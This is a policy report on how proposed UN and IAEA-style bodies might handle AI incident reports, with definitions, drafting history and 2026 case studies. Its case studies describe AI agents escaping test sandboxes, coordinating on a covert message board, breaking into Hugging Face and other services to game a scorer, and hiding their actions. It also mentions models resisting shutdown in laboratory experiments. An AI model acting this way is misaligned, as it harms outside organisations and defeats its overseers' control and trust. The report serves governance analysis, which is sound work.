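# Incident reporting in proposed UN and IAEA-style international AI bodies

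## What is an AI incident report, and why send one to an international body?

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The report may come from the company that built the system, the organisation that used it or the victim, and it goes to someone outside who can act on it or learn from it. Governments run comparable schemes for reactor faults, aircraft accidents and disease outbreaks, and under some of them, states also report events to an international body. Several proposals made since 2023 would set up international reporting of this kind for AI. Some would give the job to the United Nations, and others to a new treaty organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

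### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has published definitions for this field. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew them up after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, and officials from the European Commission and the US government helped to chair the expert group behind them. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

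- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is very broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational loss counts as harm to property. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. A developer that infringes copyright while training a model has caused an AI incident even if no one has used the model yet. An international body that took reports of every such incident would be overwhelmed, so the grades of severity that Perset and Aranda add are important. A *serious* AI incident involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparably grave damage to rights, property or the environment. An AI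 *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Under the OECD text, each jurisdiction decides what "serious" means, and many small incidents may add up to a serious one.

An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. It can be a near miss or an ongoing condition, such as a flaw in how a company trains or operates a system. Suppose a company tests an AI system inside a computer network meant to be isolated from the outside world. A weak point in that isolation is a hazard. If the system gets out but does no damage, that is a near miss. If it gets out and breaks into another company's servers, that is an incident.

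### Four different jobs

People who call for "incident reporting" often have several jobs in mind at once, and the jobs need different speeds and different powers.

*Notification* is a prompt message telling another party that an incident has happened. For example, a company finds that its software has been inside a ministry's server and tells the ministry, which can then change its passwords and search its logs. The message may be two paragraphs long and partly wrong, but it must be sent quickly, and there must be an address to send it to and a sender who feels obliged to send it.

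*Pooling* means comparing many reports to learn from them. One company's report that its AI system found a way around a network barrier looks like an isolated problem, but five such reports from different companies suggest a fault in how the industry trains its systems. Pooling can wait for weeks, and the collector can remove names, but the reports need a common format. Reports of near misses are also very useful for pooling, because they offer much the same lessons without the damage.

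*Investigation* is a later inquiry, with access to evidence, into what happened and why. Investigators need logs, interviews with staff and the technical skill to interpret both. *Verification* checks whether the statements of a state or company are true and complete. An investigation can rely on what a cooperative company hands over, but verifiers also need access to what a company would prefer to withhold. The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are a form of verification, since inspectors measure nuclear material themselves instead of accepting a state's figures.

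A body can do the first two jobs with a secretariat, a way to receive reports and some goodwill. It needs rights of access to do the other two, and someone with authority over the company has to grant them.

### Two kinds of body

The United Nations already has two bodies that might take on some of this work. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting. The Panel writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs on non-military AI to inform the Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The two bodies can request information, review it, publish and convene meetings, but neither has inspectors or the power to make a company answer questions.

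An IAEA-style agency for AI does not yet exist. The proposals describe an organisation founded by treaty, with its own staff and some power to monitor or inspect. It could in principle do all four jobs if the states with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies joined it and let its inspectors in. Several events in 2026 make it easier to judge how much either kind of body could contribute.

### The Hugging Face breach

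Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into its servers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing them and had not told them to attack anyone outside.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. The company was training research models that it never intended to release, inside isolated virtual computers. In many of these exercises, the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in shared internal software, which gradually became a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. By 4 July the agents' traffic was heavy enough to cause an outage in the shared software. OpenAI's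 security team opened an incident the next day, closed the routes it knew of and rebuilt the system. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

The test that led to the breach was a cybersecurity exam with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At OpenAI's invitation, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the records. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of these agents could already produce the answers by cheating. They entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make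 the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later established that the agents had gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and had copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. This was clearly an AI incident by the OECD's definition because it harmed property, but whether it was a serious one is debatable.

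The order in which people found out matters more for incident reporting than the technical details. The table draws on OpenAI's two accounts and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last row draws on *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned, and how |
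|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | An outage led the team to heavy agent activity, but not to the wider problem |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring picked up an intrusion by AI agents |
| 16 July | Law enforcement and the public | Hugging Face reported the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
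| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff following up an alert of 19 July connected their own agents to the breach |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI said that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Other affected services | OpenAI contacted their owners directly |
| By 18 September | European Union authorities | OpenAI notified them |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first and had shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the unknown attacker had accessed its data.

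Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier occasions on which the company missed evidence that its models were getting out of their test environments. The team that saw the message board in May did not make its significance clear to the people who handled the outage in July, and OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. The May and June escapes that did no damage outside were near misses in the OECD's sense, but OpenAI's staff did not recognise them as such.

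The outside inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent. METR and Redwood received around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and METR praised OpenAI for the precedent. But OpenAI chose the period under study, which was 7 to 13 July according to Forlini and 26 June to 13 July according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Both periods leave out the May warnings. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. So nobody independent has verified OpenAI's account of what it knew and when.

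Public authorities took different views of the same event. The law firm HSF Kramer advised in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that a victim had the same duties to report a breach as after any other cyberattack, but that the position on the attacking side was less clear. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians consider it reportable under that law in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). California, OpenAI's home state, reached the opposite conclusion under its own statute. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

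Brussels also sought more information after receiving its notice. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

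### A UN agency and an Australian health portal

Two other cases involving OpenAI's agents crossed borders more clearly, and both began before the July breach.

An independent researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI agents had targeted the public statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) more than 16,000 times between April and June. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026) that the agents seem to have started with an ordinary search for public data and turned to forbidden techniques when the site's filters blocked them. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, described the conduct as very aggressive data collection that bordered on hacking. OpenAI told reporters that it had been in touch with the UN and had offered a briefing.

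According to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), UNCTAD then confirmed that OpenAI had notified it and said the agents had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service. On those facts, the episode was closer to a near miss than to an incident. The timing was still awkward, because a few days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the UN Security Council that the world needed accurate and timely incident reporting, with common rules for classifying events.

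The delay was longer in the Australian case. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In the terms of international proposals, Australia was the *affected state*, where the harm occurred, and the United States was the *developer state*, with jurisdiction over the company that built the system.

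### What an international body could have changed

In the Hugging Face case, a report to an international body would not have helped much at first, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American and didn't need an international go-between to put them in touch. A body with contacts at every major developer could have asked each of them, on 16 July, to check whether its own agents were behind the attack. OpenAI had seen Hugging Face's announcement by the next day, but it didn't check its own agents until three days later, after an alert from its own systems. A direct question might have shortened that delay, which mattered because the agents were still working their way through OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. But the worst of the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about three days, and Hugging Face had already ended it, so no committee would have been quick enough to prevent it.

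After an incident, the two kinds of body differ greatly. The UN's Scientific Panel needed no one's permission to publish its September brief on the breach, but it had no right to demand evidence from OpenAI. An agency with a right of access could have set its own terms for an inquiry and started with May, the month that the METR and Redwood investigation left out. GovAI notes a similar gap in the EU's rules, under which OpenAI's notice triggered neither an independent investigation nor any duty to share the lessons with other developers. An international agency might fill that gap, but so could a national or European regulator with better powers.

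The chance to pool reports is a better reason to send them to an international body. Before the first Hugging Face server was compromised in July, OpenAI's agents had spent three months on a UN website in Geneva, hijacked a German wiki in May and entered an Australian government portal in June. Each affected party had only a fragment of the evidence. If all of them had reported to one body, its staff might have seen by early July that one developer's agents were repeatedly entering systems without permission, which no national regulator was in a position to see. But the victims would have had to notice the activity and recognise it as the work of AI agents, and even Hugging Face, an AI company that examined its intruder closely, could not tell whose model it was. The developer has the information that connects such incidents, so a pool of victims' reports alone would have missed much of the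 pattern.

Developers do not always report incidents, even where the law requires it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived. In another incident, which affected the programming service RubyGems, the AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A UN body should expect to receive fewer reports than the Commission if no law requires developers to send them. It could still offer companies and governments a common form. OpenAI has complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour by AI agents, and has said that it is dealing with dozens of government agencies on the matter, as PYMNTS reports from Reuters.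 Having each agency ask different questions about the same agents is bad for the company and for any government that is not among them.

UNCTAD belongs to no single state, so no national regulator is the obvious recipient of a report about an attack on it. An international body would be a natural recipient, and it could have warned other UN agencies with similar public databases. But it could not have told UNCTAD anything until OpenAI or an outside researcher had worked out what the agents were doing.

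Medicare is the case that cross-border notification fits best, because the company was in one country and the harm was in another. Under a treaty duty, OpenAI would have told a designated US government office, called a *national focal point*, which would have told its Australian counterpart. Australia, a close US ally with a capable government, might have managed through direct contact with Washington or the company. A smaller state without such contacts would gain more. How much of the three-month delay the duty would have prevented depends on when OpenAI found the breach. If the company knew in June, a rule with a deadline could have got the news to the Australian government within days. If it found the breach only in September, during its review of past agent behaviour, the delay came from OpenAI's monitoring, and a notification treaty would have saved Australia almost no time.

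## Has the United Nations decided to collect AI incident reports?

The United Nations has not decided to collect AI incident reports. Its expert advisers proposed incident reporting in 2023 and again, in a much weaker form, in 2024. The General Assembly then created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 but gave neither the task. Governments can still discuss incidents at the Dialogue, and at its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, several called for shared or compatible reporting, but governments have not agreed to set it up.

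### What the Advisory Body proposed

The UN formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to recommend how governments should manage AI internationally. Its members came from government, business, universities and civil society, and they served in a personal capacity. The body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), came out that December. It sets out seven functions for an institution, or a network of institutions, under the UN, from regular assessments of where AI is heading to compliance and accountability. The sixth function is to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response".

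That line covers three tasks. Monitoring risks means looking for hazards before anyone gets hurt. Reporting incidents includes both notification and pooling. Coordinating an emergency response is much harder, because it needs staff on call at all hours, a contact in every capital and some agreement on who may give instructions to whom. In December 2023, the Advisory Body placed information-sharing that respects commercial and security secrets more than 36 months away, or after December 2026. Its caution was reasonable, because a company that reports how an AI system got past its defences also reveals a weakness that others could exploit. The company will hold back unless it trusts the recipient to keep the details safe.

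The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* argues as strongly as before for a global system, on the grounds that AI governance has to be global to be effective, partly because the decisions behind a single incident may span several jurisdictions. The report also looks at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. A pool of incident reports run by any of those groups would start with very large gaps.

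Yet incident reporting had shrunk to one item in the Advisory Body's recommendation for a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI. Governments and other participants would share best practices, promote common understandings of how to implement governance measures, discuss the Scientific Panel's reports, and voluntarily share significant incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The recommendation does not include monitoring or emergency response.

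The recommendation's threshold is high, closer to the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope, than to its definition of a serious incident. The Hugging Face, UNCTAD and Medicare cases probably would not have met it, since none is known to have seriously disrupted a public service. Near misses would hardly ever meet it, because events that harm nobody seldom overwhelm a government agency. The recommendation therefore leaves out almost all the events that people could learn from without anyone having been harmed.

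Whether an incident meets the test also depends on which state it hits. An intrusion that a large state's cybersecurity agency handles in an afternoon could overwhelm a small state with only a few specialists. This makes some sense for getting help to weaker states but much less for spotting patterns, because one of two identical events could meet the test while the other does not.

The Advisory Body does not seem to have regarded the wording as settled. Elsewhere in the report, it described the dialogue as a suitable place to share information about incidents "such as" those that stretch existing agencies, which would allow other incidents to be included too. It also proposed workshops on reporting thresholds, the rules for which incidents a government or company must or may report.

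By September 2024, the Advisory Body had also listed functions that an international AI agency might one day have, including receiving and investigating incident reports, but it declined to recommend creating one. Such an agency would have needed new powers, whereas governments could have started the voluntary exchange at their next meeting. The report represents a majority consensus and no member had to endorse every point, so it is hard to tell how much support either idea had even among the advisers.

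### How governments wrote the mandate

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, and decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Both ideas were in the Compact's first draft, according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Compact required the Panel to promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impacts, risks, opportunities and capabilities, and the Dialogue to foster discussion among governments and other interested parties. In that summary, neither body's role includes receiving reports of any kind.

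Diplomats settled the details between January and August 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, an official calendar, lists five readings of the first full draft (the "zero draft") and three of its first revision. The table shows the mandate in five of the texts. The zero draft's wording is taken from ICC (2025), in which the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, copied out each paragraph to comment on it. The later drafts are the second and fourth revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, and the last row is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

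| Text | Date in 2025 | What people would share at the Dialogue | The Panel's nearest task to raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Best practices, lessons learned, capacity-building programmes | Scan the horizon and give early warnings |
| Zero draft | 19 March | Best practices, lessons learned, capacity-building programmes | Produce timely and adaptive assessments |
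| Second revision | 4 June | Best practices and lessons learned | Write thematic briefs as it sees fit |
| Fourth revision | 17 July | Best practices and lessons learned | Write thematic briefs as it sees fit |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | Best practices and lessons learned | Write thematic briefs as it sees fit |

None of these five texts mentions AI incidents. Incidents were missing from the start of the drafting, before governments had a full text to argue over. The elements paper included early warnings from the Panel, which might have given the Panel a reason to follow incidents closely, but the zero draft, 19 days later, left them out.

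The resolution has counterparts to three of the four purposes the Advisory Body gave its policy dialogue, but not to the fourth, incident sharing. Participants share best practices, hear the Panel present its annual report, and discuss how to make national approaches compatible. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings". The Assembly chose one meeting a year instead of the proposed two.

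It is not clear why governments left incidents out. When the co-facilitators circulated the second revision in June, they wrote that they had worked from member states' edits and from proposals to bridge disagreements (United Nations, 2025). This does not show whether any state had raised incident sharing. Governments may have rejected it in private or never discussed it.

The disputes on record were about how to appoint the Panel's members and what the Dialogue should lead to, rather than incident reporting. Under the first revision, an independent committee of 20 people would have appointed the Panel's members. The second revision dropped the committee, and Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called the new draft a "clear regression". Governments also disagreed about the Dialogue's outcome. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel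 and Global Dialogue* (2025), the third revision pointed towards a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth revision replaced this with a negotiated declaration, and the final text replaced the declaration with consultations. The ICC, which represents business, supported non-binding outcomes because, it said, participants could then exchange lessons and good practice without negotiating over wording.

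These disputes suggest that a reporting duty would have been hard to agree on, though they do not explain why incidents went unmentioned. A standing duty to tell others about failures at its own companies would be a much heavier burden on a government than a declaration.

Chan Valverde (2025), one of the co-facilitators, sent out the fourth revision on 17 July under a silence procedure, meaning the text would go through unless a state objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. This left little time for additions. Governments still made further changes before they adopted the resolution on 26 August, but they kept the wording about sharing lessons.

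### What the Dialogue may still do

Those words leave some room to discuss AI incidents. Incidents are an obvious source of lessons, and the Dialogue's listed themes include safe and secure AI, the compatibility of national approaches, and transparency and accountability. The two co-chairs of each meeting choose its main topics, so they could devote a session to incidents without going back to the General Assembly. Since the Dialogue is open to both governments and companies, a government could describe what happened on its territory, and a company could describe what its own system did. The co-chairs could even use a session for the work on thresholds that the Advisory Body had wanted workshops to do.

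But somebody has to notice an incident, record it, work out its cause and compare it with others before drawing a lesson from it, and the Dialogue has nobody to do that work. It also meets only once a year, for up to two days, so it can't serve as a notification system. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026, and a warning to other health ministries at the next Dialogue, in May 2027, would come eight months later.

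The format is also poorly suited to pooling incident reports. The Assembly asked for "open, transparent and inclusive" discussions, which suit general conclusions, but a company will not read out the part of its logs that shows how an agent got through a firewall. The resolution makes no provision for confidential reports, so the problem that the interim report had put more than 36 months away remains unsolved.

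Funding is also limited. A reporting service needs year-round staff to read reports, chase missing details and decide whom to warn. The elements paper and the zero draft proposed a secretariat for the Panel and the Dialogue, but in the resolution the Assembly asks the Secretary-General only for "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources and mandates. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The resolution's only example of how to use them is travel for participants from developing countries.

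The UN might still be able to afford something modest, such as a public list of AI incidents. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that officials from three UN agencies presented a shared online catalogue of more than 1,000 AI projects, with entries from 55 UN bodies, on the second day of the Geneva meeting. Hosting a list of incidents would take similar software. Filling it would be much harder, because agencies are glad to advertise their projects, but the most useful incident reports are often ones that the people responsible would rather not send.

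Military AI is outside the mandate. In the second revision, the drafters only described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the non-military domain. They made the limit explicit in the third, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution* (2025). In the adopted text, the limit applies to the resolution itself and to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

The limit depends on a system's purpose, but the same frontier model can have both civilian and military uses. A hospital may use a model to summarise patient records while a defence ministry uses it to plan supply routes. If the model fails both in the same way, only the hospital's experience belongs at the Dialogue. Or suppose a commercial AI agent escapes from a company's test, as OpenAI's agents did, and ends up in a military network. The resolution contains no rule for deciding whether the system's civilian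 purpose or the victim's military status counts. A government that preferred not to discuss the incident could plausibly object that it falls outside the mandate.

### What governments said in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Incident reporting came up repeatedly in a three-hour session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic and unofficial transcript.

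A science adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that several organisations track AI failures, but that they work separately and depend on reports from volunteers, and that no law requires anyone to report. The claim about the law was too broad, because the EU's AI Act contains reporting requirements. But the adviser was right that if a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no assured way to learn of it before the same thing happens there.

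Latvia gave the example of people gathering text to train an open model for European languages, who had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. The network plants material on the web so that AI developers will train on it. Other developers were presumably collecting the same articles, so a warning would have taken little effort and been useful to many of them. Latvia's delegate complained that there was "no channel to warn others", and asked for minimum compatibility between countries' incident reports, including reports of tampered data. The planted articles would count as a hazard in the OECD's terms, or as an incident if a model trained on them misled people.

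Costa Rica, one of the two countries that had led the 2025 negotiations, made the most specific proposal. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the minister who co-chaired the session, called it "minimal viable interoperability". Under the proposal, countries would agree before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, common methods for testing AI in many languages, and "interoperable incident reporting".

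Interoperable reporting is a smaller aim than the sixth function proposed in 2023. Each country would keep its own reporting scheme and files, but the forms would be similar enough for regulators to compare reports. The UN would not need to receive any reports, and no government in the session proposed that it should receive them.

Even matching the forms would take work. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the session that the firm had tried to use an AI model to map countries' AI rules onto one another and had found it harder than expected. He said "transparency" meant roughly the same thing everywhere in spirit, but an international technical standard required a company to make its model explainable, while the EU's law required logs and other evidence. "Serious incident" is likely to cause the same problem, because the OECD lets each jurisdiction define it.

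Some speakers wanted reports from people whom the Advisory Body's recommendation would have missed. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology has been developing a reporting framework that runs from recording a harm to resolving it, and wants people at the grassroots to be able to use it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, asked for reports to describe the person harmed as well as the model, so that they can later support a remedy. A wrongful refusal of welfare payments would matter a great deal in such a system, but it would not have qualified under the 2024 wording because it would never overwhelm a state agency. Poorer countries may need help before they can contribute many reports of either kind. A summary of the Geneva discussions from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, lists incident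 reporting among the tasks for which developing countries need support.

The session was also a fair test of the Dialogue as a place to share incidents, and it did not go very well. Panellists had three minutes each for their main remarks, and microphones for speakers from the floor switched off automatically when a timer ran out. The Universal Postal Union speaker's microphone cut out as the speaker began to explain what the organisation was doing about the risks of automated decisions in the mail. Latvia described its poisoned data in a few sentences, and then the chair thanked the delegate and called on the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The Centre for Responsible AI's own representative did not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out the statement.

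Neither the United States nor China spoke in the three hours after Bogantes Zamora opened the session, so the transcript does not show what they thought of incident reporting. Any reporting system for frontier AI would depend on them as the main developer states. Bogantes Zamora's opening figures for 2025 were 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States, 35 from those in China and 13 from the rest of the world.

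Australia's delegate to the Dialogue recommended building on existing international work rather than creating frameworks from scratch. OpenAI's agent had already entered the Medicare portal by then, but the Australian government did not find out for another two months. OpenAI's agents had also been targeting the website of UNCTAD, which has its headquarters in Geneva, and OpenAI's security team had opened its own incident the day before the Dialogue began. None of this was public. The delegates were discussing how countries might learn of one another's AI failures, but none of them had a channel for hearing about the several that were then under way.

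Both co-chairs of the session backed incident reporting in their closing remarks. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, wanted everyone involved in building and supplying AI to report incidents as part of their disclosures. Bogantes Zamora listed shared reporting mechanisms among the session's main points, as a way to stop a failure in one country from recurring in another.

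Despite the earlier support, incident reporting is not among the four areas of emerging convergence identified in the summary of the whole Dialogue by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The extract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four as AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks; the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills; human rights, particularly the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it. Including incident reporting would not have committed anyone to it, because the co-chairs draft the summary themselves and governments do not vote on it.

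Some governments are pursuing the subject in smaller groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists incident sharing as one of the main AI topics, after child safety, at the G7 summit France hosted shortly before the Geneva meeting. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as guests. Most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were not part of any major AI initiative did not attend. At the UN, Costa Rica's deadline for interoperable reporting is the second Dialogue, five months away. The resolution does not give anyone the job of arranging the reporting.

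## Can the UN scientific panel use incident data?

The Scientific Panel can use any incident data that is published or voluntarily shared, and it has done so twice, but it cannot force companies or governments to hand anything over. According to the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July, the General Assembly asked the Panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

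### What counts as existing research

The Panel interprets the phrase broadly. The preliminary report cites an AI developer's technical post about its own model's hacking ability and an Associated Press story about a lawsuit over a chatbot, as well as journal articles. Under that interpretation, the Panel can use a company's account of an incident, a regulator's published file or an entry in a public database.

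The Panel's members can also ask people questions, and the Panel plans "structured consultations" with scientists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed more permanent arrangements, with an advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, a second council for civil society, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The industry council would give the Panel company contacts to question after an incident, although a company could still decline to answer.

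The Panel writes in its own report that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a system's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel has less leverage than those governments, some of which can threaten a fine, and it has no means of verification. For its preliminary report, it reviewed published work and did not audit anyone's data. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, therefore went too far when he described its findings on AI and inequality as "independently verified" in a UN press release on the report.

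### The climate panel and the radiation committee

When the Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, it named two precedents, and they get their data in different ways.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published studies and takes no measurements of its own. An IPCC task force also writes the methods governments use to calculate their national greenhouse gas emissions. In the simplest method, a government multiplies an activity, such as the tonnes of coal its power stations burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released by burning a tonne of coal. Governments send the results to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, which arranges for experts to review them, so the IPCC's scientists don't have to collect the figures from governments.

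The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation asks governments for data directly. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when people worldwide were worried about fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and asked it to gather radiation measurements from member states. It still sends governments questionnaires, for example on the doses that patients and workers receive. Answering is voluntary, and many governments do not respond. The Committee fills the gaps with estimates, for instance by assuming that a country that did not answer resembles others with similar health care.

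Like the IPCC, the AI Panel assesses research, but nobody has asked it to write a method for reporting incidents, and no UN body has the job of receiving the reports. The Panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so governments could ask it for common definitions and counting rules. The climate method would not carry over completely. A tonne of a given kind of coal gives off about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it is burned, but the number of incidents per million hours of AI use changes with every new model and every new safeguard. Somebody would therefore have to count the incidents, because governments could not estimate them from hours of use with a standard factor.

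A questionnaire like the radiation committee's would be easier to start but would probably collect less information. A health ministry can ask hospitals and regulators for their records of radiation doses, but companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents. If the Panel had written to the Australian government in July 2026, the government could truthfully have answered that it knew of no breach at Medicare. The European Commission would have more to offer because developers must notify its AI Office of serious incidents, but it might not be free to share what they send.

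### Incidents in the July report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and prepared its preliminary report in about three months. In the report, the members treat incident reporting as one of three ways to watch how AI systems behave after release, alongside usage data from developers and outcomes that users report. They note that the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. They add that expanding such databases would follow the practice of other high-consequence industries.

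They are more specific about AI agents. Reporting frameworks, along with rules on liability and oversight, "need to account for attribution and operational control", meaning that a report should help establish whose agent was involved and who could have stopped it. Hugging Face knew neither when it announced its breach about two weeks later.

The Panel also uses individual incidents as illustrations. One passage recounts a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. Another, on elections, cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures across 38 countries in a year. These cases came from testimony, lawsuits and researchers' own searches. They can show that a kind of harm happens, and the Panel mostly uses them for that purpose.

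The July report relies on laboratory evidence for loss of control, such as experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. When the Panel published it, OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their test environments for weeks, but OpenAI had not announced this. The report therefore lacked the best real-world evidence on one of its main concerns.

### The September brief

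The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. According to the web summary, the brief draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Two months is very quick for an international scientific body. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The Panel also released the brief as an unedited advance version, to be updated later.

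*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together at OpenAI "in a real system, not a laboratory".

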